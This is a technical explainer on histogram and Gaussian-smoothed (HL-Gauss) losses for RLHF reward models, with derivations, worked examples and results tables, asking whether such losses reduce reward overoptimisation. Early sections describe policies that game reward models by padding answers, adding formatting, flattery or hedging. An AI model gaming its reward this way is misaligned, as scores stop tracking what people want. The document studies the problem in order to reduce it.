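# Histogram and Gaussian-smoothed losses for reward models, and whether they reduce reward overoptimisation

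## What reward overoptimisation is, and why a better training loss might reduce it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models towards goals that are hard to state as rules, such as giving helpful answers. Developers first collect judgments of a model's responses from people, or sometimes from another AI system. They then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments as a numerical score. Finally, they train the language model, now called the policy, to produce responses that score highly. The scores are only estimates, and training the policy hard against them eventually makes its responses worse even as the scores keep rising. Researchers call this failure reward overoptimisation.

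One possible remedy is to change the loss function, the measure of error that training minimises. Most reward models output a single score. A model trained with a histogram loss instead assigns probabilities to a series of score bins, and the average of that distribution is its score. In ordinary regression, where a model predicts a number from data, models often train faster and fit better with a histogram loss than with the standard loss. That advantage may not make a reward model harder to exploit.

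### Training the reward model

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the basic pipeline into three steps: train a language model that can follow instructions, train a reward model on preference data, and optimise the language model against the reward model. The reward model usually starts as a copy of a pretrained language model. Developers add a small output layer that turns the model's internal representation of a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ into one number, $r_\theta(x,y)$, where $\theta$ is the set of the model's adjustable parameters.

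If annotators rate each response on a numerical scale, training the reward model is ordinary regression. The usual loss is the squared error between the predicted score and the rating $s$:

$$L_{\text{SE}}(\theta) = \big(r_\theta(x,y) - s\big)^2$$

A prediction of 3 for a response rated 5 costs 4 units of loss, and a prediction of 4 costs 1.

More often annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The Bradley–Terry model turns such choices into scores. It treats the chance that the chosen response $y_c$ beats the rejected response $y_r$ as a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

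$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The training loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$L_{\text{BT}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)$$

If the chosen response scores one point higher than the rejected one, the model gives the annotator's choice a 73% chance and the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the chance falls to 27% and the loss rises to 1.31. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it, and Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero or fixed range. This matters for histogram losses because they build a target around a labelled number, which ratings supply directly but comparisons do not.

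### Optimising a policy against the reward model

In the reinforcement learning step the policy generates responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, which they call the reference policy. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, write the penalised reward as

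$$R'(x,y) = r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the current policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference policy. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the KL divergence from the reference policy, a measure of drift in units called nats. A response that has become about 2.7 times as likely as it was at the start incurs a penalty of exactly $\beta$.

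The KL penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model was accurate, but it doesn't correct the scores. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that the penalty behaved like early stopping in their experiments, because true quality at any given KL divergence was the same with or without it. They warned that this result may depend on their training settings. Coste and colleagues eliminated overoptimisation of a single reward model with the penalty alone, but only at $\beta = 0.2$, which considerably reduced the policy's final quality.

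Best-of-n is a simpler way to optimise. It samples $n$ responses to a prompt and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest, without changing the policy's parameters. Its KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which gives 0.6 nats for four samples, 5.9 for a thousand and 8.4 for 12,500. Each further nat therefore takes nearly three times as many samples. Reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar effect, so Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare the two methods.

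### What overoptimisation looks like

Coste and colleagues give a clear example of overoptimisation. They trained a policy with 3,000 steps of PPO against a single small reward model, then asked it for the closest airport to Seattle. It named the right airport, then repeatedly called it a major hub and a popular destination for travellers from around the world. The reward model apparently scored long answers highly whatever they contained. Best-of-n against the same kind of reward model gave a short answer, but it mentioned an irrelevant direct flight from San Francisco.

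Length is one of several such patterns. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) also lists markdown formatting, emojis and certain stock word sequences, and Lambert adds hedging, flattery and excessive apology. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the underlying problem as consistent across training methods and model sizes, with scores rising while quality stalls and then falls.

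Overoptimisation is different from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy, as Lambert explains, gets better at earning the reward model's score on new prompts as well as old ones. But that score no longer tracks what people wanted. A loss function that fixes overfitting may therefore not reduce overoptimisation.

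Measuring overoptimisation requires a measure of true quality, but human judgments are too expensive to collect at every stage of training. Gao and colleagues instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used 90,000 of those labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the smaller models while recording the gold model's scores. The learned score being optimised is called the proxy reward, and the score that stands in for true quality is called the gold reward. As optimisation proceeded, the gold reward first rose with the proxy reward and then fell, along curves regular enough to fit with simple formulas.

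Coste and colleagues reproduced the pattern with openly available models. They also ran a version with a quarter of the labels flipped, because human annotators typically agree only 60–75% of the time. In both studies, the gold reward comes from another trained model with faults of its own, so the experiments measure how far a proxy departs from that model and only indirectly how far it departs from human preferences.

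### The argument for a histogram loss

Training a neural network means repeatedly computing a gradient, which gives the direction and steepness of the loss with respect to each parameter, and taking a small step downhill. If the gradient's size swings widely from step to step, no single step size suits the whole run. The case for expecting less overoptimisation from a histogram loss starts from this point:

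1. Histogram losses have steadier gradients than the losses they would replace.
2. Steadier gradients give a better-fitted reward model.
3. A better-fitted reward model has fewer errors for a policy to exploit.
4. So overoptimisation falls.

The evidence on premise 1 consists of mathematical bounds and gradients recorded during training. Imani and White (2018), in *Improving Regression Performance with Distributional Losses*, introduced the histogram loss and attributed its success to smoother gradients and fewer training steps. Imani, Luedemann and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Histogram Loss in Regression*, extended the work with HL-Gauss, the version that centres a Gaussian on the labelled score. They measured a steadier gradient than with squared error.

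A reward model trained on comparisons may, however, have less to gain from a change of loss than one trained on ratings. For ratings, the slope of squared error with respect to the predicted score is $2(r_\theta - s)$, which grows without limit as the prediction gets worse. For comparisons, the slope of the Bradley–Terry loss with respect to the score difference is $-(1-P)$, where $P$ is the probability the model gives to the annotator's choice, so its size never exceeds 1.

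Experiments can test premise 2 by changing only the loss and comparing errors on unseen data. When Imani and colleagues did this for predicting the position of a CT image in the body, the average error was 0.098 with HL-Gauss and 0.176 with squared error. But when they trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to forecast time series, the two losses mostly gave similar errors. Reward models are large pretrained transformers, so the CT result is weak evidence about how the choice of loss would affect them.

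Premise 3 is the contested one. Testing it requires optimising a policy against reward models of differing quality and tracking the gold reward, and experiments that do this have had mixed results. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models and more training data gave higher gold rewards. They also found weak evidence that reward models with equal loss on held-out data are equally robust. *RAFT* (2023), which introduced a method of fine-tuning on the best-scored samples, likewise reports a much smaller decline in gold reward when the proxy agreed more closely with the gold model. But when Coste and colleagues compared reward models that differed only in their random seed, the one with the highest held-out loss escaped overoptimisation, while others with lower losses did not. This result shows that small improvements in fit are a poor guide to overoptimisation, but the losses were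 too close together to show that fit is irrelevant.

A lower held-out loss may not reduce overoptimisation, because the loss averages errors over all responses, while optimisation favours the responses the reward model scores highest. Suppose one reward model misjudges every response by 0.3 points in either direction, while another is exactly right on 999 responses in 1,000 and overrates the remaining one by 5 points. The second has the lower mean squared error, 0.025 against 0.09. Yet a best-of-1,000 search has a 63% chance of drawing at least one overrated response, and if it does, it will usually pick one. A reward model also learns from the starting policy's responses but then has to score those of a policy that has changed during training. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that even unlimited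 data from the starting policy does not guarantee the best reward model for the later one.

Researchers could test the conclusion, number 4, directly by training one reward model with a histogram loss and another with a standard loss on the same data, optimising policies against both, and comparing gold rewards. No published experiment appears to have done this. The closest use of HL-Gauss in language-model training is in *Start Classifying* (2026), which applies it to the critic, a network that predicts how much reward the policy should expect, and not to the reward model. Even if the histogram loss reduced overoptimisation, steadier gradients might not be the cause. A histogram loss also confines scores to a fixed range, softens the training labels and yields a predicted spread, and any of these might reduce overoptimisation on its own.

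### Two gradients under one name

"Easier gradients" can refer to two separate things, and premises 1 and 2 concern only one of them, the gradient of the reward model's loss with respect to its own parameters, $\nabla_\theta L$. This gradient is used only while developers are fitting the reward model.

The policy's training has a gradient of its own. Ackermann and colleagues give its standard form, which with $\phi$ for the policy's parameters reads

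$$\nabla_\phi J = \mathbb{E}\big[A(x,y)\, \nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $J$ is the expected reward after the KL penalty, and the advantage $A$ is the amount by which a response's reward exceeds the policy's average for that prompt. The reward model affects this expression only through its scores, which are used to compute $A$. Its derivatives do not appear, and best-of-n uses no gradient at all. Changing the reward model's loss, even to make its training smoother, can therefore affect the policy only by changing those scores.

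How easily a policy can learn from those scores also depends on how much they vary. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that the policy's objective is nearly flat when the reward model gives similar scores to the responses the policy is likely to produce. The minimum time for the expected reward to rise by a set amount is inversely proportional to the cube root of the variance of those scores, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes this minimum ten times as long. This holds even for a reward model that ranks every pair of responses correctly, and such a model can train a policy more slowly than a much less accurate one.

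A histogram-trained reward model could fit its data better and still give the policy a weaker signal if its scores were closer together. After the same number of training steps, its policy would then show less overoptimisation because training had changed it less. A stronger signal is not necessarily safer either, as Lambert warns that reinforcement learning is more likely to exploit a reward function that forms a smooth surface.

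## How to turn a score into a histogram target and read a reward back

A reward model trained with a histogram loss still returns one number per response, the mean of its predicted distribution, so the code that trains the policy doesn't need to change. *Z-Reward* (2026), which scores generated images, similarly predicts a distribution over the points of a rating rubric and returns its mean.

### From label to loss

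Developers first choose the support, the interval $[a,b]$ that the bins cover. It should be wider than the rating scale, because the target for a top rating spreads both above and below it. The extra width at each end is called padding. Developers then divide the support into $k$ bins of equal width $w = (b-a)/k$, with centres $m_1, \dots, m_k$.

Each label $y$ now becomes a list of probabilities $c_1, \dots, c_k$. HL-Gauss draws a Gaussian curve with mean $y$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and gives each bin the share of the curve's area that falls inside it:

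$$c_i = \frac{1}{Z}\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{m_i + w/2 - y}{\sigma}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{m_i - w/2 - y}{\sigma}\right)\right], \qquad Z = \Phi\!\left(\frac{b-y}{\sigma}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{a-y}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and $Z$ is the area inside the support. Dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. They depend only on the label, so developers can compute them once, before training.

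*Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues, 2024) gives short implementations for two common programming libraries. The code evaluates the curve's cumulative area at the $k+1$ bin edges, subtracts neighbouring values and divides by the total. In 32-bit arithmetic, the code divides zero by zero if a label is more than about $5.5\sigma$ outside the support. Clipping labels to the rating scale first avoids this.

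The reward model needs $k$ outputs $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_k$ instead of one. A softmax turns them into probabilities, $h_i = e^{\ell_i} / \sum_j e^{\ell_j}$. If the model represents each response with 4,096 numbers, using 100 bins increases the final layer from about 4,000 weights to about 400,000, which is negligible in a model with billions.

The training loss is the cross-entropy between the target and the prediction:

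$$L_{\text{HL}}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i \log h_i(x,y)$$

(In $h_i(x,y)$ and in the reward below, $y$ is the response, as in $r_\theta(x,y)$; elsewhere in this section it is the label.) The slope of this loss with respect to $\ell_i$ is $h_i - c_i$, so a training step raises the outputs of bins with too little probability and lowers those of bins with too much. The minimum of the loss is the entropy of the target, which measures how spread out the target is, so a perfect fit doesn't bring the loss to zero as it would with squared error. Subtracting that entropy leaves the KL divergence between target and prediction, which is zero for a perfect fit and easier to monitor.

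Once training is over, the reward is the mean of the bin centres, weighted by the predicted probabilities:

$$r_\theta(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} h_i(x,y)\, m_i$$

Imani and colleagues prove that a close fit to the target distribution keeps this mean close to the target's own mean. If $D$ is the KL divergence between the two, the squared gap between their means is at most

$$4 \max(|a|,|b|)^2 \, \min\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}D,\; 1 - e^{-D}\right)$$

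The guarantee is loose. For a four-point scale centred on zero, with support from −2.27 to 2.27, a divergence of 0.01 nats ensures only that the means lie within about 0.32 points of each other.

### A label of 3.2, step by step

Suppose five annotators rate a response from 0 to 4. Four give it a 3 and one gives it a 4, so the label, their average, is 3.2. The histogram has seven bins of width 1, centred at −1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so its support runs from −1.5 to 5.5. The smoothing Gaussian has $\sigma = 0.75$.

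The bin centred at 3 has edges at 2.5 and 3.5, which lie 0.93 standard deviations below the label and 0.40 above it. The cumulative areas at those edges are 0.175 and 0.655, so the bin holds 0.480 of the area under the curve. Dividing by 0.999, the area over the whole support, gives $c = 0.481$. The same steps give 0.012 for the bin centred at 1, 0.164 for 2, 0.303 for 4 and 0.040 for 5. The bins at −1 and 0 get almost nothing.

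A model that starts with equal probability on all seven bins has a loss of $\log 7$, or 1.95. The target's entropy is 1.19, so training can reduce the loss by at most 0.76. If the model reproduces the target exactly, the mean gives a reward of 3.197 before rounding, which is almost equal to the label. The most probable bin would give 3, which is why developers use the mean.

The predicted distribution would have a standard deviation of about 0.80, nearly all of which comes from the chosen $\sigma$. The ratings, four 3s and a 4, have a standard deviation of 0.4, so the width of an HL-Gauss prediction can't be read directly as disagreement between annotators. *Z-Reward* similarly treats its score distributions as the model's uncertainty between neighbouring scores, not as a record of how annotators voted, because its training images usually have one rating each.

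### Other ways to spread the label

HL-Gauss is one of several targets that work with the same bins and the same loss. The simplest puts all the probability in the bin that contains the label. A second splits it between the two bin centres on either side of the label, in proportion to how close each one is:

$$c_i = 1 - \frac{y - m_i}{w}, \qquad c_{i+1} = \frac{y - m_i}{w}$$

Farebrother and colleagues call this two-hot, and Imani and colleagues call it HL-Projected. (The formula in *Stop Regressing* has the two weights the wrong way round, which would turn a label of 3.2 into 3.8.) Label smoothing, a standard technique in classification, instead takes a little probability from the label's bin and spreads it evenly over all the bins. For the label of 3.2, the four targets are:

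| Target | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bin | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.00 |
| Two neighbouring bins | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0 | 3.20 |
| One bin with 10% uniform smoothing | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.914 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 2.90 |
| HL-Gauss, σ = 0.75 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.012 | 0.164 | 0.481 | 0.303 | 0.040 | 3.20 |

The one-bin target rounds each label to the nearest bin centre. If the bins are centred on whole numbers, every label between 2.5 and 3.5 becomes 3. This loses no information when all the labels are whole numbers, but it discards the fractions that come from averaging several annotators' scores.

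Uniform smoothing adds a second error. The mean of a uniform distribution is the centre of its support, here 2, so mixing in 10% of it moves every score a tenth of the way towards 2. A label of 0 is read back as 0.2 and a label of 4 as 3.8. The order of the responses stays the same, but the gaps between them shrink by 10%. Imani and colleagues found that adding more uniform smoothing only made predictions worse.

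The two-bin target decodes to the label exactly, and the HL-Gauss target nearly does, but the two losses penalise wrong predictions differently. Suppose a model puts 0.70 on one bin and 0.05 on each of the other six, and the label is 3.2. The two-bin loss is 3.00 whether the favoured bin is centred at 2 or −1. The HL-Gauss loss is 2.56 at 2 and 3.00 at −1, so it penalises a near miss less than a distant one. This only works over short distances, because the Gaussian is almost zero beyond three standard deviations, so distant bins all give about the same loss.

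### How far the score can drift from the label

The mean of an HL-Gauss target can differ from its label for two reasons. Discretisation bias arises because the reward calculation places all the probability in a bin at the bin's centre. Truncation bias arises when part of the Gaussian falls outside the support and dividing by $Z$ spreads the missing probability over the bins.

Imani and colleagues prove that, without truncation, discretisation bias is at most half a bin width. The bias approaches this limit when the label lies on a bin edge and $\sigma$ shrinks towards zero, which turns HL-Gauss into the one-bin target. With a wider Gaussian, the rounding errors in different bins largely cancel. The largest bias is about 9% of a bin width at $\sigma = 0.25w$, about 0.2% at $0.5w$, and about 0.0005% at $0.75w$. Nearly all of the 0.003-point error for the label of 3.2 therefore comes from truncation.

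Chang, Osa and Harada (2026), in *Learning the Supports for Categorical Critic in Reinforcement Learning*, express truncation bias as the probability that falls outside the support, $1-Z$, which they call the leaked mass, multiplied by the distance between the mean of what stays inside and the mean of what falls outside. In the example, about 0.1% of the curve lies above 5.5, on average some 2.5 points from the label, so the error is roughly 0.003. Developers can compute the leaked mass for every label before training.

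When neither bias matters, HL-Gauss estimates the same quantity as squared error. Imani and colleagues show that if a response has several labels, the best prediction is the average of their Gaussians, and the mean of that average is the mean label. For example, ratings of 1 and 3 for the same response produce a distribution with peaks at 1 and 3 and a reward of 2, which squared error would also give. So if two reward models trained with the two losses score responses differently, the difference comes from how they learn from limited data and generalise to unfamiliar responses.

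### Default settings

Imani and colleagues recommend 100 bins, a $\sigma$ of two bin widths and padding of $3\sigma$ at each end. The padding takes up six bins on each side and leaves 88 for the rating scale. In general, if $y_{\min}$ and $y_{\max}$ are the ends of the scale, $s$ is $\sigma$ in bin widths and $p$ is the padding in multiples of $\sigma$, the bin width is

$$w = \frac{y_{\max} - y_{\min}}{k - 2sp}$$

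For ratings from 0 to 4, this gives bins 0.045 points wide, $\sigma = 0.09$ and a support from −0.27 to 4.27. For a rating of 4, 0.13% of the Gaussian falls outside the support, and the target decodes to 3.9996. Padding also lets the model return rewards slightly beyond the rating scale, up to 4.25, the centre of the last bin.

Imani and colleagues used a $\sigma$ of one bin width and ten bins of padding on each side in their main comparisons. Their results changed little with more than 30 bins, or with $\sigma$ from 0.5 to 4 bin widths, so the recommended values are not the only ones that worked. But the evidence comes mostly from four small data sets and small networks, and they say that fine-tuning large pretrained models needs more study.

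Later work has used similar settings. Farebrother and colleagues set $\sigma$ to 0.75 bin widths, which spreads the target over about six bins. *Start Classifying* used the same ratio with 101 bins to train critics for language models. Its labels were 0 or 1, and the support ran from −0.1 to 1.1. Without the extra 0.1 at each end, every label would have been at an end of the support and lost half of its Gaussian.

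If $\sigma$ is a fixed multiple of the bin width, doubling the number of bins halves $\sigma$ in rating points. Farebrother and colleagues tested different values of $\sigma$ with 21 to 201 bins on 13 Atari games, and found that the best $\sigma$ didn't seem to depend on the number of bins. Developers who change the number of bins should therefore keep $\sigma$ constant in rating points.

The defaults are poorly suited to whole-number ratings. With $\sigma = 0.09$, the targets for ratings of 3 and 4 are eleven standard deviations apart and do not overlap. If the label is 3, a model that confidently predicts 4 then has the same loss as one that confidently predicts 0, and HL-Gauss loses its advantage over the one-bin target. The data sets behind the defaults had finer labels. In one of them, the labels were the years songs came out, and $\sigma$ was about one year, the gap between neighbouring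 labels. Thirty bins with the same ratios would give $\sigma = 0.44$ on a 0–4 scale, enough for neighbouring ratings to overlap. This is a reasonable starting point for a five-point scale, but the published tests don't cover it.

### What goes wrong with poor settings

Developers can catch most mistakes before training by converting every training label into a target, taking the target's mean and plotting its difference from the label. Imani and colleagues ran this check with 100 bins and found that the error grew when $\sigma$ was very small or very large.

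If the support is too narrow, the plot shows scores near both ends pulled towards the middle. Removing the padding from the seven-bin example leaves five bins centred at 0 to 4, which cut off a quarter of the Gaussian for a rating of 4. That rating comes back as 3.63, a rating of 0 comes back as 0.37, and a rating of 2 is unaffected. Even the original seven bins, with only $2\sigma$ of padding, return 3.95 for a rating of 4. A reward model trained on such targets learns to underrate the best responses, however well it fits them.

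Using too few bins causes problems when the bins are wide compared with $\sigma$. The error then varies with the label's position in its bin, and the model's scores cluster around the bin centres. Imani and colleagues found high training and test errors when there were too few bins. Widening $\sigma$ to match the bins doesn't fix this if the padding grows too, because the recommended padding takes up twelve bins regardless of the total.

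Some models can't have more bins because they express a score by choosing among a few rating words. For these models, *Teaching Large Language Models to Regress Accurate Image Quality Scores* (2025) builds a Gaussian from the mean and variance of several people's ratings of an image, divides it into a few levels, and adjusts the probabilities to bring their mean back to the average rating. The remaining error is 10 to 35 times smaller than with a one-bin target.

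If $\sigma$ is too large for the padding, more of the curve falls outside the bins and scores again move towards the centre. With the seven bins and $\sigma = 2$, a top rating comes back as 3.23. When Imani and colleagues increased $\sigma$, errors on training and test data fell together and then rose together. They saw no sign of overfitting in this and suggested that truncation caused the rise.

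Choosing a support is harder when the labels have no fixed range. Imani and colleagues give the example of predicting how many views an online video will get, where a few viral videos get far more views than the rest. A wide support with fine bins needs a huge output layer, a wide support with coarse bins makes ordinary videos hard to tell apart, and a narrow support doesn't cover the viral ones. The same problem arises if developers train one reward model on the raw, unbounded scores of another.

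Chang and colleagues let the model learn the ends of its own support during training. Their method penalises a wide support but requires it to contain nearly all of each target's Gaussian. Without the width penalty, training diverged. With a fixed number of bins, a wide enough support puts every label in the same bin, and the cross-entropy falls to zero without the model learning anything. On 11 simulated control tasks, the full method matched a fixed support from −100 to 100 on most and beat it on several, including some with a humanoid body. Returns in those tasks grow as the policy improves, but a closed rating scale has fixed ends, so a fixed support with enough padding should suffice for ratings.

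## What easier gradients gain in ordinary regression

The gradient of a histogram loss has an upper limit, unlike that of squared error. *Improving Regression Performance with Distributional Losses* derived this limit in 2018 and offered it as a reason for the loss's lower errors. The derivation is short and correct, but the experiments only partly support that explanation.

### The gradient bound

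Let $u$ be the list of numbers that a network computes just before its output layer, and let $w_i$ be the weights that turn $u$ into the output for bin $i$, so that $\ell_i = w_i \cdot u$. The histogram loss has slope $h_i - c_i$ with respect to $\ell_i$, so the chain rule gives these gradients for the output weights and for the parameters $\theta$ of the earlier layers:

$$\nabla_{w_i} L_{\text{HL}} = (h_i - c_i)\,u, \qquad \nabla_{\theta} L_{\text{HL}} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} (h_i - c_i)\,\nabla_\theta \ell_i$$

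Suppose that, at the current parameters, none of the gradients $\nabla_\theta \ell_i$ is longer than some number $g$. The length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths, so

$$\|\nabla L_{\text{HL}}\| \le \big(g + \|u\|\big) \sum_{i=1}^{k} |c_i - h_i|$$

With squared error the network has a single output $f = w \cdot u$. For a label $y$, and leaving out a constant factor of 2, the same steps give

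$$\|\nabla L_{\text{SE}}\| \le \big(g + \|u\|\big)\,|f - y|$$

The two bounds differ only in their last factor, which has no maximum for squared error but is at most 2 for the histogram loss. The limit is 2 because the target and the prediction each sum to 1, and the factor reaches it when they put their probability on entirely different bins.

In the earlier example, the label is 3.2 on a 0–4 scale with seven bins. A model that spreads its probability evenly predicts 2. Its histogram factor is 1.04 and its squared-error factor is 1.2. If developers restate the ratings on a 0–100 scale, the label becomes 80, the prediction becomes 50 and the squared-error factor becomes 30. The histogram factor stays at 1.04 because the bins and the Gaussian stretch with the scale, so every bin keeps its probability.

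### What the bound leaves open

Rescaling the labels can also favour squared error. With labels from 0 to 1, the squared-error factor in the example is 0.3, less than a third of the histogram factor. Developers often rescale labels this way, and Imani and colleagues did so for squared error because it improved stability and accuracy.

*Improving Regression Performance with Distributional Losses* (2018) measured the length of the output layer's gradient after each pass through the CT data, with labels scaled to 0–1 for squared error. The median length was 0.0014 for squared error, 0.0305 for HL-Gauss and 0.0640 for the one-bin target. HL-Gauss's median was about 22 times squared error's, but the length of squared error's gradient varied much more around its median.

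How much the gradient's length varies matters more than its typical length, because these experiments used Adam. This optimiser divides each parameter's gradient by a running average of its recent size, so multiplying the loss by a constant hardly changes training. The bound limits the gradient's length but doesn't determine how much it varies below that limit, so the evidence for steadier gradients comes from measuring them.

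The ceiling is also a poor estimate of the histogram gradient's length. For the output weights, squared error's gradient has a length of exactly $|f-y|\,\|u\|$, which equals its bound, while the histogram gradient in the example has a length of $0.46\,\|u\|$ against a bound of $1.04\,\|u\|$. In addition, $g$ and $u$ depend on what each network has learned, so they may differ between the two losses. Imani and colleagues make this point about the one-bin target. It has the same ceiling of 2 as HL-Gauss, but it pushes one probability towards 1 and the rest towards 0, which makes the weights grow and probably raises $g$.

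To connect short gradients with low test error, Imani and colleagues rely on a theorem about stability. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, consider two copies of a model that start from the same parameters and train on $n$ examples each, where the two data sets differ in one example. If the loss is convex and smooth and the steps are small enough, a step on a shared example can't push the copies further apart. A step on the differing example, which has a 1 in $n$ chance of coming up, adds at most $2\alpha G$ to the distance between their parameters. Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $G$ is the greatest possible length of the gradient. Moving the parameters by a distance $d$ changes the loss by at most $Gd$, so after $T$ steps the expected difference in loss between the copies is at most

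$$\frac{2G^2}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t$$

The same quantity limits the expected gap between the training loss and the loss on new data. Smaller gradients and fewer steps both reduce it.

This doesn't show that a histogram loss will generalise better than squared error, because $G$ depends on the units of the loss. Halving a loss halves $G$, but the step sizes must double to produce the same training run, so the bound halves even though the trained model is the same. The theorem therefore can't rank a cross-entropy in nats against a squared error in squared rating points. It also requires a $G$ that holds for all parameter values, while the histogram bound holds only at the current ones. For neural networks, whose losses aren't convex, Hardt and colleagues prove a weaker result that allows the number of steps to grow only slightly faster than the number of examples.

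The theorem is also limited to new data from the training distribution, so it gives no guarantee for a reward model scoring responses from a policy that has moved away from that distribution.

### Results on four data sets

Imani and colleagues compared losses on four data sets, using the same network for each loss except for the output layer. They chose the network's size to suit squared error, left HL-Gauss untuned, and repeated each comparison on five random splits of the data. The table gives the mean absolute error, the average distance between prediction and label.

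| Data set | Label | Training examples | Squared error: training / test | HL-Gauss: training / test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT Position | Position of an image in the body, 0–100 | 42,800 | 0.140 / 0.176 | 0.061 / 0.098 |
| Song Year | Release year, 1922–2011 | 412,276 | 5.76 / 6.02 | 5.79 / 5.90 |
| Bike Sharing | Bikes rented in an hour, 0–1,000 | 13,911 | 14.5 / 31.0 | 14.3 / 25.5 |
| Pole | A telecommunications measure, 0–100 | 12,000 | 0.77 / 1.13 | 0.35 / 0.71 |

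HL-Gauss reduced test error by 44% on CT Position, 37% on Pole, 18% on Bike Sharing and 2% on Song Year. On Song Year, even linear regression came within 13% of squared error.

These gains have two sources. On CT Position and Pole, the gap between training and test error was almost the same for both losses (0.036 and 0.037 on CT Position, 0.36 and 0.37 on Pole). HL-Gauss did better there only because it fitted the training data more closely, as easier optimisation should produce. On Bike Sharing, the training errors were nearly equal, but the gap fell from 16.6 to 11.2 with HL-Gauss. Song Year shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. The stability theorem is about this kind of reduction in the gap, but a shorter training run can't explain it here because both losses trained for the same number of passes through the data.

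HL-Gauss's advantage also depends on the error measure. Root mean squared error gives more weight to large mistakes, and on this measure HL-Gauss lost its advantage on CT Position (0.274 against 0.267 for squared error) and Pole (2.67 against 2.58), but stayed ahead on Bike Sharing (43.7 against 48.2). The CT Position figures are unstable, as HL-Gauss was ahead in the 2018 runs (0.200 against 0.295). Still, the gains are clearer for typical errors than for rare large ones, and a policy that searches for overrated responses benefits most from large errors.

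### Which part of the loss produces the gain

HL-Gauss differs from squared error in several ways at once. Imani and colleagues therefore trained networks that shared only some of its features. Their test errors were:

| Training method | CT Position | Song Year | Bike Sharing | Pole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.176 | 6.02 | 31.0 | 1.13 |
| Squared error, noise added to labels | 0.152 | 5.96 | 28.5 | 1.06 |
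| Squared error, gradient clipping | 0.148 | 6.01 | 29.4 | 1.07 |
| Absolute error | 0.162 | 5.67 | 27.6 | 0.94 |
| Mixture of Gaussians | 0.153 | 5.94 | 26.3 | 0.90 |
| Softmax, squared error on the mean | 0.122 | 6.00 | 29.5 | 0.99 |
| Softmax, squared error for each bin | 0.105 | 5.95 | 27.8 | 0.95 |
| Histogram loss, one bin | 0.335 | 5.91 | 26.7 | 1.26 |
| Histogram loss, two neighbouring bins | 0.103 | 5.92 | 26.2 | 0.74 |
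| HL-Gauss | 0.098 | 5.90 | 25.5 | 0.71 |

Gradient clipping shortens any gradient that exceeds a set length. If occasional long gradients were the main problem with squared error, clipping should recover most of the gain. It recovered 36% on CT Position, 30% on Bike Sharing, 15% on Pole and 6% on Song Year. This suggests that occasional long gradients explain only part of the gain. It doesn't rule out the optimisation account, because clipping is a crude way to steady a gradient.

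A softmax output recovered more of the gain. On CT Position, a network with bins and a softmax came close to HL-Gauss, at 0.105, even when its loss was a squared error summed over the bins. A simpler version applies squared error to the mean of the predicted distribution, so it changes only the form of the output. It recovered about 70% of the gain on CT Position but only 19–35% elsewhere. Some of the gain that developers might credit to the histogram loss therefore comes from the output layer, which also confines predictions to a fixed range.

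The one-bin target shows that steady gradients aren't enough for accurate predictions. Imani and colleagues found that it trained about as smoothly as HL-Gauss, but its error on CT Position was nearly twice that of training with squared error. Rounding labels to the nearest bin centre accounts for this. With ten bins of padding at each end, 80 bins cover the labels from 0 to 100, so each is 1.25 wide. Rounding therefore shifts a label by about 0.31 on average, and the network's training error was 0.309. On Bike Sharing, where rounding is small compared with the prediction errors, the one-bin target easily beat squared error.

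The two-bin target removes the rounding and comes within 5% of HL-Gauss on all four data sets. On these tasks, most of the benefit comes from predicting bin probabilities with a cross-entropy loss and labels that decode correctly. The Gaussian's shape adds a small, consistent improvement.

### Extra information or easier optimisation

After several kinds of tests, Imani and colleagues rejected the idea that a network learns more about its inputs by predicting a whole distribution than by predicting only the mean.

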